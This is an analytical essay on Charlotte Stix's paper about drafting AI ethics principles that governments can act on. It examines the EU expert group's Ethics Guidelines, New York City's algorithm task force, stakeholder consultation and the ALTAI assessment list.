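# Charlotte Stix's "Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy"

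## The paper and the problem it addresses

*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, by Charlotte Stix, is about how to draft ethical principles for artificial intelligence so that governments will turn them into policy. It appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in February 2021, after governments, companies and professional bodies had issued many sets of AI principles and ethics guidelines. Stix, a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, thought that few of them had changed what any government did. She proposes that people writing such documents first study the existing situation, consult widely with outsiders, and provide the means to carry out the principles. She bases most of this procedure on how the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI were developed by an independent group of experts, who presented them to the European Commission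 in 2019.

Stix calls principles produced by such a procedure Actionable Principles. She uses "principles" broadly. In a footnote, she applies the term "AI Ethics Principles" to every document that outlines policy for developing and deploying AI on the basis of ethical considerations, so a long report with explanations and checklists still counts as one set of AI ethics principles.

### The wave of principles and the complaint against it

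Most of these documents were new when Stix wrote. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 initiatives had published one. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, surveyed the field that June and found many kinds of sponsors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had just issued its principles, and ministers of the G20 economies had agreed on a non-binding set derived from them. The engineers' association IEEE had produced two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Baidu and the campaign group Article 19, had eight "tenets". Daly and colleagues asked whether any of these principles were legally enforceable in a given country, and whether engineers could build them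 into a working system.

Stix complains that shifts in government policy traceable to a particular set of principles were "few and far between". She allows two explanations. Policy takes time and most of the documents were less than two years old, so it may have been too early to judge them. Or they may already have had as much influence as documents of that kind could have. She does not choose between these explanations, although the choice matters a good deal for her proposal, because drafters would not need a new procedure if the documents only needed more time.

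Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had given a fuller account of why principles might have little effect, based on a comparison with medicine. Reviewers had noticed that AI ethics documents were converging on a handful of principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics. The European expert group's four were respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In medicine, such principles have influenced training, codes and clinical decisions. Mittelstadt argued that they owe this influence to the institutions around them, and that AI development had no equivalent institutions.

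Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a formal duty of loyalty. Companies that build AI owe their main duties to shareholders, and their work has no equivalent of the patient. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often in response to abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine has ethics committees, accreditation schemes and professional boards that turn principles into rules for particular hospitals. A negligent doctor can also lose the licence to practise, whereas software engineers in most countries don't need a licence. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software professionals and students. He also cited a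 meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general, which found that they had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

He also argues that reasonable people disagree about concepts such as "fairness" and "dignity" for deep political and philosophical reasons. A document can win wide agreement by using these words and leaving them vague, but this leaves the disagreement unresolved, and developers then have to decide as they see fit what a fair system does.

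That was the position in 2019, five years before the European Union's AI Act. Mittelstadt wrote that the approach could still count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. Stix wants something similar. Unlike a voluntary code, a law can impose duties and penalties for breaching them. But a government cannot legislate a shared professional history, and a statute that demands "fairness" without further detail leaves the dispute over the word's meaning unresolved.

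A harsher criticism is that some of these documents were never meant to work. Ethics washing is the use of ethical language to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing conduct. Mittelstadt found the suspicion "difficult to dismiss", since a company's public commitment to principles gives lawmakers a reason to hold off on regulating. Stix cites several versions of the charge. Luciano Floridi and colleagues warned of superficial proposals with commercial or political motives, Elettra Bietti of a "performative facade", and Ben Wagner of ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. Stix replies that the critics mostly target industry, while her subject is government policy. This only partly answers them, because companies can sit on the committees that advise governments. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who was a member of the European expert group, made the charge against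 the Ethics Guidelines, and Stix herself acknowledges that unbalanced participation can contribute to ethics washing.

### The expert group and the Ethics Guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence on 14 June 2018. According to an earlier survey of European AI policy by Stix, the Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open call, with 23 from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, a balance that critics later disputed. One working group dealt with investment and policy, and another drafted the Ethics Guidelines with input from all the members. The draft came out in December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019. In her survey, Stix noted that the draft expressed the experts' opinion and was not an official Commission document. Like any advisory body, the group relied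 on others to act on its recommendations.

According to the Ethics Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page glosses them roughly as follows:

- Human agency and oversight: an AI system should leave people able to make informed decisions, and humans should supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
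- Privacy and data governance: whoever runs the system should protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it.
- Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, what its limits are and, in terms that suit them, how it reached a decision.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to everyone, whatever their disability.
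- Societal and environmental well-being: the system should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and its makers should consider its effects on society and the environment.
- Accountability: somebody should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have a way to seek redress.

A list like this shows why Stix worries about the gap between principles and policy. Her example is the principle that "an AI should not unduly influence human agency". She does not attach it to any of the seven requirements, but it fits under human agency and oversight. Few people would object to it, but it gives a civil servant little guidance because it does not specify which systems it covers or when influence becomes undue. Stix writes that such a principle may be too broad both in what it requires and in the range of applications it tries to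 cover.

Stix chose the Ethics Guidelines as her case study because they are grounded in fundamental rights and, in her view, had directly informed European Union policy. She says they supplied the basis for the legal obligations that the European Commission proposed in 2020 for "high-risk" AI systems. The Commission similarly describes the expert group's work as "central" to its approach to AI.

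### What counts as actionable

The clearest sign that a government has acted on a set of principles is a law or strategy that refers to a specific section of the document. Stix also counts enabling or preventive policy measures that build on the document's recommendations. She adds that Actionable Principles could steer research funding towards areas that matter to society and influence taxation, public education and social security. One of her examples is rethinking retirement systems in response to automation.

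A government could act on the principle about human agency in several ways, though Stix does not take the principle this far. It could add a clause to consumer law that forbids chatbots to pose as people. Grants for tools that detect synthetic voices, or school lessons about such voices, would also count as action, even if neither mentioned the principle.

Stix's wide definition is sensible, since much of what governments do about a technology happens through budgets, but it makes success hard to measure. Hardly anyone outside a ministry can tell whether a set of principles changed a budget, which is much harder to check than whether a statute borrowed a phrase. Stix also gives no rule for deciding when such an influence is large enough to qualify as success. Her complaint about the existing principles has the same weakness, because she gives no count to support "few and far between", and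 under her definition some successes would not appear in any legal text.

Stix is concerned with the large share of AI principles that address governments, such as those of the OECD or the US Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body whose principles the Department of Defense adopted. Her complaint does not extend to principles that companies or researchers write to govern themselves, since these are not meant to inform government policy and have not failed if they don't influence it. She does not rule out that Actionable Principles might also shape professional codes, trade union demands or consumer habits, which would be welcome additional effects.

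Stix also limits the paper to how principles should be developed, leaving open what they should contain. She describes a tension between the ideal outcome and "workable pragmatic outcomes", which a strict ethicist may consider second-best but which can get a principle into policy. She focuses on the pragmatic outcomes because earlier work had mostly been about identifying the ideals. The obvious worry is that a good procedure could make a poor principle influential, and nothing in the three pathways would stop a well-run committee from adopting one. Stix accepts that the framework is confined to procedure for now, and treats it as a way to help ethical enquiry reach policy.

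Stix wants to improve AI ethics principles, but she does not argue that new principles are the best tool for governing AI. A prominent alternative was to start from international human rights law, which already has legitimacy and broad consent. Supporters of that approach, including Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger, objected that AI ethics principles may guide those who sign up to them but "do not establish a broad governance framework". Stix declines to rank the two approaches, and she expects her improvements to overlap with what human-rights advocates were already asking for, such as dialogue across sectors.

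### Stix's part in the process she studied

Stix states in the paper's declaration that she coordinated the expert group she uses as her case "during the writing". She adds that she neither disclosed nor used confidential information and identifies no conflict of interest between the post and her academic research.

Stix most likely coordinated the group in its second year, after the Ethics Guidelines were finished, when it was testing and revising the assessment list that went with them. In her survey of European AI policy, which she wrote while the guidelines were still a draft, she appears as a research associate at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and an adviser to the company Element AI. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven, also describes herself as a former coordinator, and a short biography, Knowledge4Innovation's *Nathalie Smuha*, places her in the role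 during the work that produced the guidelines. The journal received Stix's paper on 6 June 2020, and the group's mandate, which the European Commission had extended by a year after June 2019, ended that July. By the time of a 2021 conference, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Charlotte Stix* biography listed the coordinator's job as her most recent one.

None of this discredits the paper, which relies on public material and cites the group's critics. But the judgement that the guidelines had a "significant policy impact" comes from someone who was working for the group at the time, so it needs checking against other evidence. Stix completed her doctorate in April 2023, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Supervised Work* list. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page now names her as Chief Governance Officer of the company, which studies whether advanced AI systems covertly pursue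 objectives their makers did not intend.

### The three pathways

Stix's procedure has three stages. Before drafting, the group writing the principles makes a "preliminary landscape assessment", a study of the relevant technology, society and existing law. During drafting, it relies on "multi-stakeholder participation and cross-sectoral feedback", which covers both the group's membership and how it gets input from people outside it. The stage after publication consists of "mechanisms to support implementation and operationalizability", meaning tools and methods that help governments and developers apply the principles.

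In practice the stages overlap. Stix wants consultation before, during and after drafting, and the expert group published its toolbox inside the Ethics Guidelines. Stix draws the pathways for drafting and publication from the case study, where she singles out the expert group's diversity of voices, repeated rounds of feedback and supporting tools. She adds the landscape assessment herself, by analogy with the impact assessments that government departments make before they introduce new regulation.

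## Before and during drafting: studying the landscape and consulting widely

### What a landscape assessment examines

In the technical part of a landscape assessment, Stix wants the drafting group to find out which capabilities and applications exist, what might speed up or slow down their spread, and how soon society is likely to change as a result. The group should also find out how well the public and policymakers understand the subject, what worries them, and whether they can take part in discussing it. Finally, it should check which of the issues existing legislation covers.

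Stix applies this to her principle that "an AI should not unduly influence human agency", using the example of synthetic media (computer-generated sound, pictures and video). An assessment might find that no technical tools can catch all synthetic audio and video, and that civil society knows too little about what the technology can do. It might also identify California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act of 2018, which requires online bots to identify themselves so that they don't mislead people. The act does not apply to everything an AI system produces. For instance, it would not cover a video with a cloned voice if a person uploaded it rather than a bot.

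Stix does not rewrite the principle in light of these findings, but a drafter could use them to write something like "whoever publishes synthetic audio or video that people could mistake for a recording must label it". A civil servant could start work from that wording, but hardly from the original. The gap in the Californian law is a reason to attach the duty to the material instead of the account that posts it. Because detection is weak, the duty has to fall on the publisher, and the drafter should expect that publishers who ignore it will be hard to catch.

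The narrower version also leaves out a lot, such as a video app that keeps a teenager watching until three in the morning, or a chatbot that flatters its user into buying something. Either might affect human agency more than an unlabelled video does. Once an assessment shows drafters which problems they can do something about, they will be tempted to drop the others. Stix would probably accept this, since she prefers workable outcomes to ideal ones. But she does expect assessments to reveal some neglected conflicts, such as that between useful AI applications now and the climate harm their energy use causes for later generations.

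### New York City's task force

Stix cites New York City as evidence that skipping this step does damage. In August 2017, city council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or assist the police. City officials doubted that this was feasible and worried about security. By December the council had replaced all the disclosure requirements with a task force, and it passed the bill 47 to 0. The resulting law, Local Law 49 of 2018, gave the task force 18 months to recommend, among other things, which automated decision systems the city should oversee, how people affected by a decision could get an explanation, and how to find out whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group.

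The fullest account of what happened next is by Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" she edited for AI Now, a research institute in New York. The task force never got a list of the systems that city agencies were using. Its members from outside government asked repeatedly, but many agencies refused to cooperate or gave selective information about a single system. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs admitted that the task force had not reviewed any system the city used. The task force had also not agreed on a definition of "automated decision system", which it had been discussing since the previous summer. AI Now then compiled its own chart of known systems from press reports and public documents.

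The city released the task force's report in November 2019. Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of AI Now, said that it "could have been written without a task force convened", according to WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019). Richardson and her contributors concluded that such a task force needs a budget for independent experts and the authority to demand information about every existing system, without special exemptions. They added that it should be able to choose a representative sample if there are too many systems to study. They wrote their shadow report in anticipation of the city's report, which they did not formally review, so the shadow report is better evidence about the task force's process than about its result.

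Stix says that critics traced the task force's weak recommendations partly to a lack of resources for a landscape assessment. Richardson's chronology suggests that a lack of power mattered more, since the members could not make the city share the information it had. Better information might not have been enough either, because the recommendations were advisory, as the task force acknowledged at the front of its report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The case does support a modest version of Stix's claim, that people cannot write specific recommendations about systems they have not been allowed to see. Anyone can study synthetic media from published research and statutes, but studying how a government or a company uses AI depends on its cooperation. Stix recognises this when she says that drafters need the authority to gather information as well as the resources.

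### Who drafts, and when outsiders have their say

Stix wants the drafting group to be diverse and representative, with "an outsized say" for the people an AI system is most likely to harm. She argues that good policy has to work for all of society. That would justify giving these people a seat, but an outsized say needs a further argument. Heymans and Heyman (2024) support one in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*. They describe marginalised communities as having minimal influence on the design of AI policy, even where AI may harm them, while large technology companies have both power and a good public image. If each had one seat, the companies would still have more influence through their lobbyists and staff time.

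People at risk also know things that experts don't. In New York, two tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers told the task force at a public forum about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their homes. One of the chairs and another member met the tenants' association a few weeks later. Richardson and her contributors argue that such people should be members of these task forces, not just consulted by them, and that governments should offer them pay or childcare so that they can take part. Stix does not say how much extra weight they should have, or who decides which groups are most at risk.

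Even a well-chosen group cannot have the knowledge of hundreds of outside stakeholders, and Stix thinks a closed group easily falls into groupthink. She therefore wants the group to consult outsiders before, during and after drafting.

Most groups that consult do so before drafting. They invite presentations or written submissions, often in reply to a set of questions, as a committee of Britain's House of Lords did for its 2018 report on AI. The drafters learn what people are worried about and what difficulties they already have. But the drafters have to know what to ask, and the respondents have to guess what would be useful. Broad questions attract generic answers, and the drafters may miss the relevant ones among them. Small organisations can't spare much time for this, which is one reason Stix wants the landscape assessment done first.

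Consulting people during drafting gives them a text to criticise, so they can point to specific sentences that won't work. Stix considers this rare, and names Australia's AI ethics framework and New Zealand's draft algorithm charter as exceptions alongside the European guidelines. It also has drawbacks that she doesn't mention. By then the drafters have settled on a structure and may have little time to change it, and they don't have to accept the feedback.

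Consultation after publication can show why nobody is applying the principles, or which assumptions have gone out of date. Stix would like the drafters to use the answers to revise the document, which they can do only if their group still exists and has a mandate to revise it. The European group was able to revise its assessment list after a pilot in 2019.

The consultation on the draft Ethics Guidelines is an example of consulting widely under time pressure. The expert group published its draft on 18 December 2018, and people could comment on each section through an online form. The original deadline was 18 January. A Commission official explained that this date would let the group discuss the comments with member states on 22 January. After many requests, the organisers extended the deadline to 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI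 Ethics Guidelines* (2018). Comments sent during the extension would have come too late for the meeting with member states. Respondents had about six weeks in total, including Christmas. The experts then had a little over nine weeks to work through the comments and finish the text. They received over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

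Some of the comments were quite specific. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group* (2019), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out methods that the draft did not mention and covered lessons from cybersecurity and different models of openness. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the final text was more streamlined than the draft and covered existing legislation and conflicts between ethical requirements in more detail. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the comments. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recalled commenting on the draft and later helping a member of the group prepare some passages, none of which appeared in the final version.

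Unequal access can also go unnoticed when many people take part in a consultation. About 1,000 people could give feedback on the EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI, but campaigners quoted by Euronews (2025) found that the companies developing the models had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs.

### Agreeing on a word and disagreeing about its meaning

Stix hopes that broad consultation will also help with what she calls "fuzzy boundaries". In a 2020 analysis by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, over 81% of the AI principles documents recommended safety and security. Stix contrasts this apparent consensus with Green's 2018 argument that people and societies differ over how safe something has to be before they call it safe. On this view, she writes, people would perceive an AI system as safe only if it passed the median of everybody's thresholds.

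The median does not really solve the problem. Suppose that five people would accept a driverless car that kills at most 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 people per billion kilometres. The median is 5. A car that kills 4 would meet that limit, but two of the five would still consider it unsafe. If those two are cyclists, who bear the risk without riding in the car, Stix's rule about an outsized say would count against using the median.

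Part of the trouble with "fairness" is vocabulary. Stix cites Alice Xiang and Deborah Raji, who found in 2019 that technical researchers were using legal terms about fairness without the legal knowledge to use them as lawyers do, and that lawyers had the same difficulty with technical terms. An engineer and a lawyer could both sign a document that calls for fair AI and mean different things by it. The engineer may call a hiring system fair because it makes errors equally often for men and women, while the lawyer may want to know whether the employer can justify the criterion the system uses.

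Consultation can clear up this sort of misunderstanding, because once the engineer and the lawyer have explained themselves, the drafters can write down which meaning they intend. It can't resolve the disagreement over the driverless car, where everyone understands the question but wants a different answer. Stix concedes that consensus may be impossible on many topics, and in a footnote she describes the purpose of dialogue more cautiously, as identifying tensions. That description seems right to me, but it means someone still has to decide, and her framework doesn't specify who or by what rule.

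The expert group had to deal with this over long-term risks. Thomas Metzinger and others had written a section on the possibility of AI systems that become independent or conscious. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, an article published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, that two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. It was reduced to a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic.

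### The charges against the expert group

Critics had objected to the group's membership from the start. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, with 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM and three from trade associations. They found four experts in ethics and no academic specialist in data protection. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business representatives, though out of 56 members, and only six civil society organisations. It reported that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi and Andrea Renda, both academics with such ties, denied that the money had affected their work. A Commission spokesperson defended the mix of disciplines and views, and said the group had few ethicists because its work "didn't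 only focus on ethics".

The most serious complaint concerns "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for proposing them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The last item is close to Stix's principle about human agency but is much more specific. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives threatened to leave if it stayed. The final version uses "critical concerns" instead. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat in the group and takes some funding from technology companies, also criticised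 the dominance of industry and pressed for red lines.

Much of this account relies on Metzinger's testimony, although another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also said that industry had got the term removed. Industry was not alone in threatening to withdraw, as the quarrel over long-term risks shows. In an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

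Stix acknowledges the complaints about membership. She suggests that the Commission could handpick underrepresented organisations outside the open call, and gives the European Network Against Racism as an example. But the Commission chose this group's members, so it already had the power to correct the balance. EUobserver reported from internal documents that the Commission had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies than it ended up with.

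### Whether ethics washing is only industry's problem

A public body set up the expert group, which makes it an awkward case for Stix's reply that ethics washing is largely a charge against industry. Metzinger, who made the charge, told Klöver and Fanta that politicians also sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation.

The Commission also had something to gain. In her earlier survey, Stix observed that a vision of "ethical AI" could distinguish the EU from the United States and China. Metzinger similarly described trustworthy technology as a selling point for a Europe that had fallen behind, in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021). In New York, by comparison, no company played the leading role, and the mayor responded to the task force's report by creating the post of algorithms officer. Richardson dismissed this as an effort to "seem like they did something", in Nextgov's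 *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019).

A better argument on Stix's side is that principles cannot be a substitute for law if they end up in one. The European Union later legislated, so the accusation that the Commission wanted ethics in place of regulation looks weak in hindsight. The accusation of delay is somewhat stronger. Klöver and Fanta reported that the expert group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. Whether or not anyone intended it, this gave companies that opposed stricter laws a few more months without them.

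The intentions of participants in AI policy are very hard to establish. Heymans and Heyman, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reviewed 27 studies to find ways of identifying such intentions. They found little research on hidden agendas, and they note that claims about political motives behind AI guidelines generally lack a robust method to support them. They discuss a framework by the political scientist Allan McConnell, in which researchers ask who is hiding what, from whom and by what means, though McConnell accepts that a hidden agenda is difficult to prove scientifically. Heymans and Heyman think the most promising method is ethnography, in which a researcher observes the process as it happens. In a body like the expert group, this would require the consent of the people whose motives were in question.

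Stix asks drafters to consult widely and repeatedly, but she does not ask them to publish which comments they accepted, who requested deletions, and what reasons they gave. With such a record, outsiders could have checked Metzinger's account of the red lines without guessing at anyone's motives.

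## After publication: giving governments and developers the means to act

Stix wants a document that sets out AI principles to specify who should carry them out and how. She cites a 2019 study by Schiff and colleagues on how often groups draft AI ethics principles without concrete plans for implementing them, or even a clear audience. If a document recommends that AI systems be open to audit without saying who should act, developers can wait for auditors to tell them which records to keep, while the auditors wait for a ministry to give them the right to inspect them.

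Stix's remedy is to supply the principles with a toolbox of technical and non-technical methods. The technical methods in the Ethics Guidelines included system architectures, testing, explainability research and indicators of service quality. The non-technical ones ranged from public awareness and diversity measures to standards, certification and regulation. Stix takes the inclusion of non-technical methods as a sign that engineers can't produce trustworthy AI by themselves.

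### The tools Stix suggests

Several of Stix's technical examples concern testing. A developer could have a red team attack the system to find its weaknesses, or check how the system handles data unlike its training data. Stix wants developers to repeat such tests after release. She also suggests explainability methods, which show something of how a system reached its output and so help people challenge that output. Other examples are techniques that protect personal data, and requirements for representative data, since a system may work badly for groups that rarely appear in its training data.

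Stix's main non-technical example is the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system might harm. She cites the Canadian government's version and the expert group's revised assessment list. Organisations could also change how they hire, adopt codes of conduct and give staff a safe way to report concerns about a system. Drafters could accompany a principle about the environment or future generations with a recommendation to fund research on algorithms that need less computation.

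Audit trails, the records that let someone reconstruct what a developer did, appear under both headings. This makes sense because engineers have to keep them and someone else needs the right to read them.

The most ambitious suggestion is that civil society should be able to call out and halt harmful systems. Stix does not explain how. The New York tenants got a hearing, but the task force had no power to stop their landlord.

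### The human agency principle in use

Stix doesn't apply these tools to her principle about human agency. To go beyond her paper, suppose a country has adopted the narrower version, which requires publishers to label realistic synthetic audio and video.

A company that sells a video generator could build a label into every file. Its red team would then crop, compress and re-record the videos to see whether the label survives, and repeat the tests whenever new editing software comes out. Explainability methods would help little here, because viewers need to know that a video is synthetic, not how the system generated it.

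The regulator would want an audit trail so that, if someone complained about an unlabelled video, an inspector could check it against the company's log of what the generator had produced. The log would also reveal a good deal about the company's customers, so the toolbox would have to include limits on who can read it. Certification could save the regulator from inspecting every generator on the market.

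A citizens' group doesn't have the code or the log, so its best tool may be a list of questions. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) describe the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives residents questions to ask policymakers and technology vendors about an automated system. In the imagined country, a tenants' association might ask whether the housing office uses cloned voices in its phone calls, and where a tenant deceived by one can complain.

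### The pilot of the assessment list

The expert group tested its assessment list on the people who would have to use it. The list is in the third section of the Ethics Guidelines, and an organisation uses it to answer questions about its own system under each of the seven requirements. According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, one question in the 2020 version is whether independent third parties can audit the system.

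The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Stix reports that it included 50 day-long interviews with selected companies and two surveys, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents. People could also comment on the European AI Alliance, a platform with over 4,000 members. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the launch, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). Reed Smith, a law firm, reports in its *Is your AI trustworthy?* note that over 450 stakeholders had registered a few days before the close. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* page, more than 350 took part. If these last two figures count the same thing, roughly 100 of those who registered did not follow through, a reasonable dropout rate for a long, voluntary questionnaire.

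The feedback concerned the list's feasibility, content and structure, and its relation to existing rules and best practices. The expert group published the revised list, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* site, it is shorter, has fewer overlapping questions and lets users skip questions made irrelevant by earlier answers. The group also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. These last two changes matter more than the shorter, simpler format. For instance, a company asked whether it keeps "appropriate" records (an invented example) could say yes regardless of what it keeps.

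An organisation that completes the online version of ALTAI gets recommendations and a chart of its self-assessed scores on the seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that the organisation's system meets them, according to the disclaimer in its *How to complete ALTAI* instructions. The Commission adds that the list creates no legal obligations towards third parties. According to the Commission, the Ethics Guidelines also give no guidance on the "lawful" part of trustworthy AI, so a company could give itself the top score on every requirement and still be breaking the law.

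Researchers were still trying out the list in 2026. For the feasibility study *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, three researchers and the company that provided the case each independently completed the list for an off-the-shelf product recommender. This use is demanding because a company that buys a finished system may not know how the supplier trained or tested it.

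### Studies of ethics toolkits

Developers are the most obvious users of a toolbox, but the Ethics Guidelines did not give all of them enough practical guidance. SE-ML, a project on software engineering for machine learning, found that guidelines for trustworthy AI did not specify actions for developers. It added 14 practices to its own catalogue to cover the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines.

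Wong and his co-authors looked at a wider range of toolkits. In May and June 2021 they followed references in recent research and searched Google as a practitioner might, and found 57 candidates. They kept 27, leaving out those that showed little sign of use, and coded how each one described ethics, its users and the work involved. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27, and a government agency had produced one. Three were for policymakers or government leaders.

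Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even when their makers called fairness both a social and a technical problem. The makers often recommended talking to affected people but rarely explained how to find them or how much influence they should have. One toolkit written partly for governments recommended "power-aware" engagement with the community but gave no method for it. The toolkits also offered little help to an engineer whose manager wants to ship the product anyway. Wong and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so their counts don't show how common these features are across the whole field, and they studied the toolkits' texts but didn't observe anyone using the toolkits.

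Ayling and Chapman, in *Putting AI ethics to work*, came to a similar view by comparing AI ethics tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. Of the 169 documents they collected between May 2019 and December 2020, only 39, including ALTAI, contained a practical tool. Nearly all the tools were for internal self-assessment, and only five had any external element, such as verification by a third party or a public register. All 16 of the impact assessments used a checklist or questionnaire, but only five included a process for public participation, which is mandatory in environmental impact assessment. The people most likely to be harmed by a system, and even its ordinary users, seldom took part in applying the tools or using the results. Ayling and Chapman noted that the Ethics Guidelines' table of stakeholders left out users and customers.

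Both collections date from before the AI Act, when organisations used almost all such tools voluntarily. They are good evidence of which toolboxes were available when Stix wrote, but weaker evidence of what a regulated company does now.

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, doubt that better tools would be enough. They argue that almost all tools for translating principles into practice are either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets developers pick whichever meaning of fairness or explanation suits them, and some explanations hide an injustice. A strict tool imposes one answer where society has not agreed on any, and applies it in settings as different as a hospital and a school.

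ALTAI illustrates the difficulty because organisations may select the questions that seem relevant to their system and add others. This is sensible for a list that has to cover both medical software and product recommenders, but it also lets a company leave out awkward questions. The expert group made evasive answers harder by removing vague adjectives, but it did not require organisations to answer the questions.

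Morley and her co-authors add that many tools can detect a problem, such as a biased dataset, but offer little help in fixing it. They also found little evidence that using the tools had made AI systems easier to govern. Developers often treat an assessment as a single test to pass and forget, which can give them a false sense of security. Stix's request for repeated testing partly addresses this problem. Some of the article's authors worked at Digital Catapult, which offers start-ups its own ethics framework, and they don't exempt that framework from the criticism.

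They also defend principles against the charge of being impractical. They argue that nobody faults a country's constitution for being of no direct use in regulating medical appliances, because more specific legislation does that job. The comparison is useful to Stix, but it also suggests that after publication a government most needs help writing the legislation.

### Tools for developers and tools for ministries

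Stix concludes that testing protocols, dialogue across society and audit trails provide "tools to move from principles to policy". But most of them help an organisation comply with a principle after someone else has settled what it requires. An official drafting the labelling rule has to decide whether satire needs a label, which agency will handle complaints and how large the fines should be, and the company's red team can't answer those questions.

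The table sorts her examples, including those she takes from the Ethics Guidelines, by what each kind of user could do with them.

| Example | Use to a developer | Use to a ministry making policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability, privacy protection, red-team testing | Building and checking a system | Indirect: shows what a law could reasonably demand |
| Representative data, audit trails | Better performance, evidence for auditors | Possible legal duties, once someone specifies which data and records |
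| Impact assessments, including ALTAI | Finding likely harms | Small, unless the ministry sees the results from many organisations |
| Staff reporting channels, hiring practices, codes of conduct | Changing its own workplace | Small, unless the ministry wants to make them compulsory |
| Standards, certification, regulation | Rules to follow | These are policies already, and the ministry still has to design them |
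| Funding for efficient algorithms | Grants to apply for | Direct: a ministry can put it in a budget |

The research funding is the only part a ministry could act on more or less as it stands. Including regulation in the toolbox is close to circular, since regulation is one of the results the toolbox should help bring about. A ministry can also use ALTAI to check an AI system it buys or runs, as any other organisation can, but it learns little from this about what to require of others.

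In Stix's defence, legislators are more willing to demand something if they know it can be done. A working method would have weakened the New York officials' doubts about the original transparency bill. A pilot can supply such evidence too. Reed Smith wrote in its note that feedback on the assessment list would feed into the Commission's policy-making, and it would be useful to learn how several hundred organisations had fared in trying to meet the seven requirements before anyone turned them into law. For that purpose, the Commission needed to know what respondents had found difficult more than it needed the finished checklist.

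On 26 June 2019, the day the pilot began, the expert group also published its Policy and Investment Recommendations for policymakers, which called for 33 actions, as Inside Privacy reported. Stix does not discuss this document, although it is closer than the assessment list to what her third step requires. The document also makes the Ethics Guidelines harder to use as a case study, because policymakers were getting direct advice from the same experts at the same time.

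Some of the other available tools were better suited to officials' needs. Ayling and Chapman's collection includes standard clauses for municipalities on the fair use of algorithmic systems. A town that wants its suppliers to explain their systems can start from such clauses instead of paying a lawyer to draft them from scratch. The resulting contract would count as government action under Stix's broad definition of policy.

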